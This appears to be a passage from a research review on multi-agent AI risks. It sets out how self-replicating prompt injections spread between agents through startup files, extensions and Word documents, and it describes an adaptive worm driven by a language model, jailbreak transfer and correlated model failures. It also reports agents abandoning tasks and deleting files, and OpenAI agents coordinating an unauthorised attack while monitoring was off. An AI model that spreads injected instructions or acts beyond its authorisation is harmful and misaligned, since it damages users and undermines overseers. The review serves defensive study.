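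Most of these benchmarks used models from 2024 and early 2025. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, for parts of their defence and did not name the model behind the agents. An and colleagues found that GPT-4o was easier to mislead than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so greater capability does not guarantee resistance. Newer models make fewer errors when nobody interferes. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), teams of six agents running on models such as GPT-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 98.6 percent of questions correctly after five rounds without an attack. But Gong and colleagues also included recent models, and every one of them copied some wrong drafts.

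Some reports of spreading errors may result from how researchers count errors. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdrew an earlier claim that agents contaminate one another when they share all their messages. In the experiments, teams of three agents planned a trip, and one agent's instructions named the wrong destination. A language model scored the outputs and flagged any statement that contradicted the facts. Sharing messages appeared to raise the error rate from 29 to 55 percent.

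The scoring model had also flagged agents that mentioned the wrong destination to point out the conflict. When Rodrigues counted only claims that agents asserted themselves, the increase disappeared. Of 50 outputs by teammates that had seen the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another agent or source and one gave the correct destination. No person has yet checked these labels. But in teams running on a Llama model, 2 of 40 outputs adopted the error. Xie and colleagues excluded rejected claims when they measured the spread of false notices, but their codeword test would have counted an agent that quoted the codeword only to question it.

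The travel agents had two advantages over the agents that copied wrong drafts. Their instructions told them to point out discrepancies, and they could report a conflict without having to settle it. Gong and colleagues required a single final answer, so their agents could not state that their sources disagreed.

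## Instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent

A false claim spreads through a team because agents repeat it as they work. An attacker can also write text containing an instruction to pass it on, which is called a self-replicating prompt injection. An agent reads the instruction in an email, file or message, follows it as if it came from its user, and copies the text to where another agent will read it. The text can then reach agents that the attacker cannot contact.

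### The reproduction number

The reproduction number R is the average number of agents that each infected agent goes on to infect:

R = c · p

Here c is the number of other agents an agent contacts while infected, and p is the chance of infection at each contact. Each generation of infections is R times as large as the one before. The table starts with 100 infected agents that each contact ten others.

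| Chance per contact | R | New infections in generation 5 | In generation 10 | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 200 |
| 9% | 0.9 | 59 | 35 | 1,000 |
| 12% | 1.2 | 249 | 619 | grows until uninfected agents run short |
| 30% | 3 | 24,300 | 5.9 million | grows until uninfected agents run short |

If each agent carrying the text passes it to fewer than one other on average, each generation is smaller than the last and the spread stops by itself. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same threshold in terms of contacts. If each meeting passes the text on with probability p, the text tends to spread exponentially when each agent meets more than 1/p others.

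The longer an agent stays infected, the more contacts it has with other agents. Suppose it contacts three others per session, and each contact has a 10 percent chance of passing on the instruction. The average number of agents it infects, R, is 0.3 if the instruction disappears when the session ends, but 3 if a file preserves the instruction for ten sessions.

Even when R is above 1, an infection can die out early by chance. With ten contacts and R at 1.2, a single infection dies out about two thirds of the time, but if an attacker starts ten separate infections, the chance that all of them die out is less than 2 percent. Defenders can stop the growth without protecting every agent, because infected agents can't infect immune ones. They need to protect more than 1 − 1/R of the agents, which means more than two thirds if R is 3.

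### Early demonstrations

Researchers demonstrated such attacks in 2024. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built Morris II, named after a computer worm that spread across the internet in 1988. It targeted email assistants that search stored messages for relevant passages before writing a reply. An assistant could copy a malicious message from the store into its reply, which would carry it to the recipient's assistant. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari passed malicious instructions between agents on a team. In *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues used an image that made models ignore their safety rules, and reported that it could spread exponentially through a million simulated agents. If the number of infected agents doubles every round, one infected agent becomes more than a million in 20 rounds.

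In these attacks, shared memory stored incoming text and images unchanged, so the software did much of the copying. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) also point out in *AgentWorm* that Morris II used simplified assistants and stopped influencing an assistant once it no longer retrieved the poisoned message.

### A team of six coding agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues, from the AI company Anthropic or its fellowship programme, studied text that has to persuade agents through ordinary messages. They call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if agents that adopt it pass it on.

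In their first experiment, six agents shared a programming project. One had instructions to spread an ideology and could only send messages. Of the four ideologies tested, two were mostly harmless (concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems). The other two were the dominance of one country and the supremacy of AI over people. To find effective wording, the researchers had a language model rewrite the instructions over several generations and kept the versions that spread best.

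Each of the other agents had a private memory file. At the end, each received a message saying that its context was about to disappear and inviting it to record what was important. A language model then scored the file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, meaning clear advocacy of the ideology, counted as infection, so an agent that had only chatted about whales would not qualify. But the test could miss agents that rarely used the file, and DeepSeek V3.2 did not record its views on AI welfare, apparently because it was less capable.

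The ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The harmless ideologies spread more widely. The researchers refined the harmful texts only on Gemini 3 Flash, so the comparison favours some models. GPT-5.4, for example, may have resisted partly because nobody had adapted the text to it. The evidence that Claude Haiku 4.5 resists harmful texts is stronger, because the researchers tried to refine such texts on it and failed every time.

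In a second layout, the first agent could reach only one teammate, which could reach the rest. Far fewer agents became infected because the text usually failed to spread beyond that teammate. Much of the apparent spread in the fully connected team had therefore come directly from the first agent. An agent that infects five teammates has a reproduction number of 5, but the outbreak still ends if those five infect nobody else.

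Infected Gemini teams sometimes abandoned their tasks, wrote files to preserve the message and discussed converting or excluding teammates that had not adopted it. Seriously harmful actions were rare, but in one of the 20 trials where the message was about AI supremacy, an agent sent a command to the cloud platform it was running on.

### A chain of agents that forget

The second experiment tested whether a mind virus could survive many steps. Two agents talked for ten turns each, and then the software erased their conversation and kept only their files. One was an ordinary memory file. Another described the agent's personality and goals, and the software loaded it into the model's instructions at every start. The design follows OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running personal agents.

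The researchers infected one agent through this startup file and introduced it to a batch of uninfected ones. Afterwards, a language model read each new agent's files and counted the agent as infected if the files contained the message and would probably lead the agent to pass it on. The infected agents then met the next batch. Because the batches stayed the same size, the experiment measured p at each step rather than the size of a real outbreak.

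Ideologies often changed as they passed from agent to agent. After several steps, one text about American dominance had become a note about the agents' dependence on the Linux software they ran on. Agents passed on such weakened versions just as often as the originals, so a high infection rate did not mean that the original goal had survived. Texts that agents copied exactly kept their content longer.

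The researchers also tested four texts that each asked for one action, which was to advertise a cryptocurrency in a file, secretly mark the user's files, delete files or run an unknown installation script. After refinement, all four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Harmful content is therefore harder to spread, but it can still spread, especially if the text gives a harmless-sounding reason for the action. Some agents inspected the installation script and did not run it, but still passed on the request to run it. A fifth text, meant to make agents leak secrets, failed completely on Claude Haiku 4.5 but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

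The place where an agent stored the text made a large difference:

| Agent passing on the text | Infected the next agent | Did not try or failed to convey it | Next agent did not accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, text in startup file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, text only in other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

For R to exceed 1, an infected agent would need to meet two others if the text is in its startup file, or six if the text is elsewhere. If every agent met four others, R would be 2.2 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. Preventing agents from changing their own startup files could therefore stop an outbreak. The estimate is rough because only 12 percent of infected agents put the text elsewhere, and those agents may have been less convinced by it to begin with. An attacker could also refine the text to spread better from ordinary files.

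### Models, tasks and surroundings

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action texts. Even the first agent, which had the text in its startup file, refused to follow it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its startup file was otherwise empty. But GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action texts as Claude Haiku 4.5. A model's general ability predicted its resistance poorly, and resistance to one kind of content did not carry over to another.

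Agents with no task or defined role were the easiest to infect. A coding task helped mainly by distracting infected agents, which returned to their project and did not pass the text on. Agents also trusted messages less when their instructions described the setting as a social network. But a well-defined personality did not protect agents against the action texts. For example, an agent playing a pirate accepted the text and replied in character.

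Many of the successful texts shared themes of consciousness, echoes and science-fiction networks. The model that wrote them tended to produce these themes from the start, so their frequency does not prove that they help. Removing them usually weakened the texts, especially the harmful ones, but some versions without them still spread well, and a filter that looked for such language would miss those versions.

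### One paragraph of warning

The most effective defence was one paragraph in the startup file. It explained what a mind virus is and told the agent to refuse any request that came with an instruction to pass it on. With this warning, none of the action texts spread. Warned agents also often persuaded infected ones to delete the text from their startup files.

The researchers then tried to refine texts to overcome the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 candidates, none had spread beyond the first step, and the most successful version of the advertisement reached that step in only about 5 percent of attempts. The warning works well because texts that lasted had to ask openly to be copied, which a warned model can easily recognise.

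This test used only Claude Haiku 4.5 and a fairly simple search. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine the text with a jailbreak, an input that makes a model ignore its rules, or find wording that leads agents to repeat it without being asked. The warning could also make agents refuse legitimate requests, such as a manager asking every agent to forward a notice to its team.

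An operator does not have to warn every agent to stop the spread. If each infected agent meets six others and infects half of them, R is 3. Warning 90 percent of agents at random would reduce R to 0.3 if the warning always works. But if the unwarned agents mostly talk to one another, the text could still spread among them.

### How large is the risk today?

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. Developing one for a particular goal takes considerable resources, and it may not work on other models or in other settings. Attackers also often have easier options. For example, in a coding team whose agents share one computer, controlling a single agent may give access to everything. On a social network, automated accounts can reach every agent without persuading any of them to repeat a message. Developers' existing work against jailbreaks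 also provides some protection.

Data from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, support this conclusion. After removing one large spam campaign, the researchers searched about 700,000 posts made up to 18 March 2026. They found roughly 2,000 attempts by about 400 authors to spread something like a mind virus, but no clear case of repeated spread from agent to agent. In the most prominent case, seven accounts, probably controlled by one person, posted at regular intervals. A few other agents followed the request to post, but activity soon died out when the seven stopped, so R was probably well below 1. Text refined for a local copy of such a network also failed, except when the researchers combined it with conventional malware.

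The risk could grow as companies connect more specialised agents. An attacker might then need to pass through several agents to reach one with valuable permissions. A large outbreak would also be hard to clean up, because any agent still infected could reinfect the others. Operators would have to reset most of the agents at the same time or make them immune first.

### Worms in OpenClaw

Zhang and colleagues tested a self-replicating attack on unmodified OpenClaw, which had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. They ran 2,250 trials on isolated private networks, using five language models, three routes of infection and three kinds of harmful task. The attack succeeded in 63 percent of trials and spread over as many as five steps. An adapted version achieved similar infection rates on Hermes Agent, an independently developed program.

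The most successful route, at 82 percent, used a third-party extension that one agent recommended to another. Extensions are copied exactly, so they avoid the gradual changes in model-written text that were the main reason chains of infection weakened. If the trials were evenly divided among the three routes, the other two succeeded about 54 percent of the time on average. This is close to the 55 percent that Papadopoulos and colleagues measured for agents with infected startup files, although the models and methods differed. In the attack on OpenClaw, an infected agent could try repeatedly and send follow-up messages, so these rates are higher than the chance of infection from a single passing message.

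The two studies differ more in emphasis than in results. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that simple defences work and that no outbreak had occurred on Moltbook. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw's own sandbox, which separates an agent's tools from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely. But the controls needed to break the cycle were off in every public configuration they examined, so they did not reduce R there.

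*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), which demonstrated similar spread in three open-source frameworks, proposes sealing important configuration files against changes, keeping an agent's free-form summaries out of trusted long-term memory, and restricting risky actions after the agent has read outside material. However, an agent whose instruction files are sealed can't use them to store what it learns about its user's preferences.

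### Documents, email and OpenAI's simulations

The copying step also works in Microsoft Word. Joos (2026) reports in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* that Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document where Microsoft's Copilot assistant could read them but people could not see them. When a user asked Copilot to write a new document based on that one, it followed the instructions and copied them into the new file. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March 2026, but two attempted fixes failed. Måløy published the finding after 144 days, with no fix in place, and withheld the text of the attack.

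People spread this instruction by reusing documents, without the agents contacting one another, so R depends on how often people reuse each document. If Copilot copied the instruction one time in four, a report reused for one other document would have an R of 0.25, while a template used for 20 documents would have an R of 5. A company could reduce the risk considerably by checking its templates first. Måløy showed that the cycle works, but nobody has measured how quickly the instruction would spread in an office.

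TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes a similar flaw in ChatGPT, found by the security company Radware, that could have let an instruction spread through users' inboxes. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025.

In June 2026, OpenAI found self-replicating injections while training its own models. It uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which learns to write prompt injections by competing against models that learn to resist them (OpenAI, *GPT‑Red*, 2026). The company gave this kind of attacker the additional goal of making the target repeat the injection somewhere others could read it. It published the results on 25 September.

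*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) summarises examples in which agents copied injections into emails, files and workplace chat messages. In one, an agent also deleted a folder of reports. The tools were simulated, and each example involved one agent making a copy rather than a chain of agents. According to *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026), a Chinese trade press report, OpenAI had seen no sign of such an attack in a real incident. The tests used GPT-5.5 and a model based on GPT-5.4-mini, so fairly recent models could be made to copy an injection. The examples do not include a reproduction number.

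OpenAI now includes self-replication in the attacks it uses for training and expects future models to resist it better. Its earlier results suggest such training helps. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections, but self-replicating ones usually arrive indirectly, through emails and documents. Even a low failure rate may not stop the spread if agents have many contacts. If infected emails fool an assistant 3 percent of the time and each infected assistant writes to 100 others, each infection causes three more on average (R = 3).

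### A worm that uses a model to choose its attacks

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of worm, built by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere. This malicious software uses a language model to decide how to break into computers. The computers it attacks need not run any AI, so a warning to language-model agents would not protect them.

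An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, and owners can stop it by fixing the flaws it relies on. The Toronto worm uses an AI model to examine each computer and choose an attack to suit it. Anyone can download the model, and it runs on powerful computers that the worm has already taken over. No AI company can therefore stop the worm by closing an account, and each new infection costs the attacker nothing.

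The researchers released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. In seven days, it gained full control of 23.1 machines on average (70 percent) and copied itself to 20.4 (62 percent). Guan and colleagues report that 73.8 percent of the network was exploited, but that figure matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the worm identified, rather than by the 33 machines.

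Only 44 percent of attempts to take control succeeded, but the worm's copies kept trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of three would succeed 82 percent of the time. Two thirds of the failures came from faulty attack code rather than the wrong approach, so a worm using a model that writes better code would probably spread further. The worm also used public security notices to exploit flaws disclosed after the model's training had ended, succeeding in 41 of 67 attempts. Such attacks leave organisations less time to install fixes after a flaw becomes public.

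The researchers made some things easier for the worm. They planted at least one vulnerability in every machine and gave the worm ready-made tools for installing copies, because the model often made mistakes without them. In the main experiments, the model ran on a shared pool of processors, so the worm did not depend on the computing power it captured. In a separate test, the worm set up the model on a captured machine in 69 percent of 32 attempts.

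The researchers did not design the worm to hide, so *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) considers the experiment stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, security executive Trevor Horwitz argues that real company networks are messier and have more defences. He expects attackers to use AI for separate parts of an attack before they release a complete worm of this kind.

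Existing measures such as repairing known flaws, cancelling stolen passwords and dividing a network into separate parts can still stop the worm. Cleaning machines one at a time may fail because surviving copies can infect them again, just as agents still infected with a mind virus can reinfect cleaned ones. The worm also changed its own code several times when an attack or an attempt to copy itself failed. The researchers placed their containment controls outside the simulated machines, where the worm could not reach them.

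## One weakness shared by many agents

Agents that share a weakness or an input can all fail at the same time, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The agents need no contact with each other, whereas a worm has to reach its victims one after another. Simulated trading programs failed this way when they read the same forged headline. The shared element may be a language model, a piece of software or a source of data. An attacker needs only one input that works and can send it to every agent.

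### The beta-factor model

Suppose five programs check every payment, and each misses 10 percent of the fraudulent ones. If their misses are independent, a fraudulent payment gets past all five with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Suppose instead that 20 percent of each program's misses come from a cause that affects all five, such as a type of fraud absent from their shared training data. That cause alone lets 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 percent of fraudulent payments past all five programs, 2,000 times as many as when the misses are independent.

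Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. If each of n components fails with probability p, and a fraction β of those failures comes from a shared cause that disables them all, the chance that all n fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

| Checkers | All fail if β = 0 | All fail if β = 0.05 | All fail if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% | 2.05% |
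| 5 | 0.001% | 0.50% | 2.00% |

Extra checkers soon stop helping because they shrink only the second term. With β at 0.2, even a thousand checkers would all fail in 2 percent of cases, while three checkers with β at 0.05 would all fail in about 0.6 percent.

The model is simplified, since many real causes affect only some of the components. It also describes cases that arise by chance, but an attacker who finds the shared cause can produce it every time, and the five checkers are then no better than one. A low β measured on ordinary cases does not rule out such a weakness.

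### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, whereas random choice would give 33 percent. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

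Models from the same developer agreed more often, but on the first set this raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no stated connection between them.

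These percentages count how often two wrong answers match, not how often models are wrong together, so they are not values of β. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured joint failure directly. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A calculation based on how often each pair failed together predicted only 2.3 percent. With so few problems, the true rate could be between 3 and 8 percent, but a shared cause would produce this kind of gap. Comparing models two at a time therefore understates how often they all fail together.

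Flawed test questions can inflate measures of how often models agree. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. On a few of them, nearly all the models chose the same answer. The researchers traced this kind of agreement to faults in the test.

Copies of a single model share even more errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which tested how well models infer what a teammate is thinking, separated two reasons for this overlap. Some cases were hard for every model, which by itself made joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as common as they would be if errors were independent. The rest of the overlap was specific to each model and grew with accuracy. This model-specific overlap was absent in GPT-5.4-mini but multiplied joint errors by a further 1.66 in Claude Opus 5.5. Mixing models removes only the model-specific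 overlap.

### What a vote can correct

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. In a million random tests, the versions failed together much more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents and obtained 48 usable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The main cause was that many programs made the same geometric mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

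The researchers then took majority votes in every group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group. One very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, and a vote corrects a fault that only one member has. But nearly a third of the groups still failed because of the shared mistake, on an average of 416 of the 429 inputs on which any majority could fail. Anyone who knew those inputs could make these groups fail at will.

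In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option in 87 percent of cases, which concentrated their votes on that option.

The two results differ partly in what they compare. Ron and colleagues compared the vote with an average program, and 27 of their 48 programs never failed, so the best programs beat the average voting group in their study too. A vote is most useful to someone who cannot tell in advance which member is best. Agreement is also a weak sign of correctness. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of a three-agent triage system in which 57 percent of the errors occurred while the agents agreed.

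### Do attacks work on more than one model?

Models that make the same mistakes on exam questions are not necessarily vulnerable to the same attacks. More direct evidence comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts at prompt injection. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then tried 2,679 successful attacks on the other models.

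The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models, 44 to 81 percent of the time depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1 percent of the time. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit something basic about how models follow instructions to defeat strong safety training, and that other models share this weakness. One family of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

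The competition probably overstates transfer somewhat, because participants could adapt a successful attack to other models before submitting it. They could also see the agent's whole conversation, which a real attacker rarely can.

Attackers can practise on a model they download and run themselves. *JailBound* (2026) developed jailbreaks on a fairly small Qwen model and then tried them unchanged on other models. The jailbreaks succeeded 21 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 percent on a small open model from Google. In *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreaks, the method that transferred best had an average success rate of about 43 percent. Even at the lowest of these rates, an attacker who tries ten different attacks has a 91 percent chance that at least one succeeds, if the attacks succeed or fail independently.

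### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike caused one of the largest common-cause failures by accident. Its Falcon program runs deep inside the operating system and frequently receives files describing new threats. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Windows computers that had received it crashed.

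Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1 percent of the total. The effects were disproportionately large because many organisations that run critical services used CrowdStrike's Falcon software. TechTarget reported that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies. The fault did not spread from one computer to another. Macs, Linux machines and computers that were offline during the 78 minutes when the faulty update was available were unaffected.

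The fault was small. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the new file made Falcon read a 21st input when the program supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon had never needed to read it. The software that checked new files before release approved this one because it relied on a definition that wrongly assumed the program would supply 21 inputs.

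CrowdStrike sent the file to all its customers without trying it on a small group first. If it had started with 1 percent of them, the crash would have hit about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The company now releases these files in stages and lets customers decide when and where to install them. It sends the files quickly to protect customers against new threats, and both measures delay that protection.

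An attacker would first need control of the supplier's release process, which is much harder than making a mistake in it. The bug alone would not have provided that control, since it let the program read the wrong part of memory but not write to it. With that control, the attacker could time a failure to do the most damage, and could steal data or issue commands instead of crashing machines. The 2024 crash was obvious at once, so CrowdStrike could withdraw the file quickly. Staged release, which works well against faults that appear early, works less well against a deliberate change whose effects come later. Recovery could also take longer, because customers would have reason to distrust the supplier's next update, including the repair.

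### Copies that misbehave together

A shared model could also make many agents pursue the wrong aim at the same time. In an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argued that developers underestimate this risk. An agent may behave well in most situations but misbehave in a particular one, where other copies of it would probably misbehave too.

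Anderson writes that agents may influence one another through messages, or that something in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository, may affect each of them separately. The second route is a common-cause failure. Suppose 1,000 agents each misbehave on one day in 1,000, for an average of one per day. If the causes are unrelated, the incidents are spread out and a monitoring team can deal with them. If the cause is a file that all the agents read on the same day, none misbehaves for 999 days and then all 1,000 misbehave together.

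The argument draws on a 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI agents, during a security test, coordinated an unauthorised attack on another company. The incident shows that many copies can go wrong together, but it is weak evidence for the second route. The agents were exchanging messages and working on similar tasks, so we can't tell a shared weakness from mutual influence. Anderson also notes that the agents that joined in may already have been looking for ways to cheat, and that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test.

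Anderson recommends monitoring a group of agents with a model from a different family than theirs. *PlanFlip* (2026) supports this with an experiment on teams of agents that plan a task before carrying it out. When a team's critic ran on the same model as its planner, an instruction planted during planning also biased the critic, so the corrupted plan passed review.

### Diversity or uniformity

Suppose each model has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that an attacker finds and exploits this year. A company can run all its agents on one model or divide them equally among five.

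| Arrangement | Some agents lost | All agents lost | Average share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Five models, unrelated flaws | 41% | 0.001% | 10% |
| Five models, a fifth of flaws shared by all | 35% | 2% | 10% |

Diversity leaves the average loss unchanged but replaces rare total failures with more frequent partial ones. This helps only if the remaining agents can carry on. According to the load-sharing formula for pumps, four fifths of the agents can take over all the work if they have at least 25 percent spare capacity. With less, losing one model overloads the others, and diversity makes a complete breakdown about four times as likely.

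Whether a mix of models helps also depends on the attacker's aim. If every agent can read a confidential file, an attacker who wants the file has to fool only one agent, and five models offer more ways in than one does. The company would do better to use the most robust model everywhere, given how widely attack success rates varied in the competition. If several checkers must all approve a payment, the attacker has to fool all of them, so a different model helps even if it is somewhat weaker. Voting rules that tolerate a limited number of hostile members also depend on diversity, since one shared flaw could let an attacker control more members than the rule tolerates.

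Models bought from different companies may still fail in the same ways. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that developers train on overlapping public data, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. It cites a study in which combining models brought less than half the gain in reliability that would be expected if their failures were independent.

Measuring behaviour may work better than comparing labels. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how different 38 models were by testing how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to their answers. They then measured shared errors on separate benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different 0.086. When the models were instead compared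 by the meaning of their answers, the most similar and most different pairs scored almost the same, at 0.141 and 0.139. The overall relationship between measured difference and shared errors was weak, and even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

Each additional model also costs money to test and monitor, and a flaw common to all of them takes longer to remove. If a developer is equally likely to release a fix at any time within 30 days, one fix takes 15 days on average, but the last of five independent fixes takes 25. An attacker can keep using the flaw on the last model until it is fixed.

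Keeping some agents on an older version of the same model is a cheaper way to add diversity. CrowdStrike's customers could stay one or two versions behind on the main Falcon program, but not on the threat files, so this option could not protect them in July 2024. Older versions also keep flaws that newer ones have fixed, and attackers can learn about those flaws from the published fixes.

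## Reaching agreement when some agents are hostile

A group of agents that runs on several different models can still make a bad joint decision if an attacker controls a few members. Computer scientists call such members Byzantine agents. They may behave arbitrarily, for example by telling one agent to proceed and another to stop. Rules that keep the honest members in agreement date from around 1980, and researchers have recently begun to apply them to language-model agents.

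### The Byzantine generals problem

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagine an army whose generals communicate only by messenger, and some of whom may be traitors. A commander sends the order "attack" or "retreat" to the lieutenants. A solution has to meet two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they obey the order the commander sent.

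Generals who want to vote can each take a turn as commander and announce an opinion. The loyal generals then all have the same list of opinions and can follow the majority.

With three generals, a single traitor makes a solution impossible. Suppose lieutenant A receives an order to attack, but lieutenant B reports receiving an order to retreat. B may be a traitor lying about a loyal commander's order, in which case condition 2 requires A to attack. Or the commander may be the traitor and have sent them different orders. A can't tell these cases apart, so A has to attack in both. But if the commander is the traitor, B has to retreat by the same reasoning. The two loyal lieutenants then do different things, which violates condition 1.

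Larger groups fail in the same way if a third of the members are traitors. If nine generals could cope with three traitors, three generals could each simulate three of the nine and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Without signatures, n members can therefore tolerate f traitors only if n is at least 3f + 1.

Four generals can reach agreement despite one traitor by adding a round of messages. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander ordered, then obeys the majority of the three versions, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal one still has at least two true versions. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three orders, so they reach the same decision. With more traitors, the generals have to pass on reports of reports, and the number of messages grows quickly.

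| Traitors | Generals needed | Rounds | Messages in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 120 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 3,024 |

Unforgeable signatures remove the one-third limit. Even with three generals, the lieutenants can show each other their signed orders, and two conflicting orders with the commander's signature expose the commander as a traitor. A vote on the generals' own opinions still needs enough loyal voters to outweigh the traitors. Agents can also agree on a false value. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty radar could give every computer the same meaningless reading. A system therefore also needs several radars or some check on sources, such as the claim-ancestry defence for language-model teams.

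### Resilient averaging

Agents that only need to settle on a common number, such as a speed or a temperature, can use a cheaper rule that needs no relayed messages. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a rule in which each agent repeats three steps:

1. Of the neighbours' values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
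2. Of the values below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own.

F is the number of hostile neighbours an agent should be able to withstand. Suppose F is 1, an agent's value is 12, and its neighbours' values are 10, 11, 13 and 100. The agent discards the highest value, 100, and the lowest, 10, then averages 11, 12 and 13 to get 12. Averaging all five values would give 29.2.

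Under plain averaging, a single agent that never changes its value can pull all the others to it. The filter prevents this as long as no honest agent has more than F hostile neighbours, because it then discards any false value outside the honest agents' range. But a hostile agent can still influence the result within that range. In a simulation with 14 agents, the best-connected one could have steered the group to any value between 0 and 1, the range of the starting values. Such influence hardly matters if honest agents report temperatures between 19 and 21 degrees, but it would matter if their estimates of a price ranged from 10 to 1,000 dollars.

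### How well connected the network must be

The filter can also prevent honest agents from agreeing. Suppose eight agents form two groups of four, and each agent has links to everyone in its own group and to two members of the other. One group starts at 10, the other at 20, and F is 2. Every agent sees two values from the other group, discards both as extreme and keeps its own value. The groups never agree, even though no agent is hostile and splitting the network would require removing five agents.

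LeBlanc and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter measure called network robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. The network of eight is not 3-robust, because every agent has only two neighbours outside its group.

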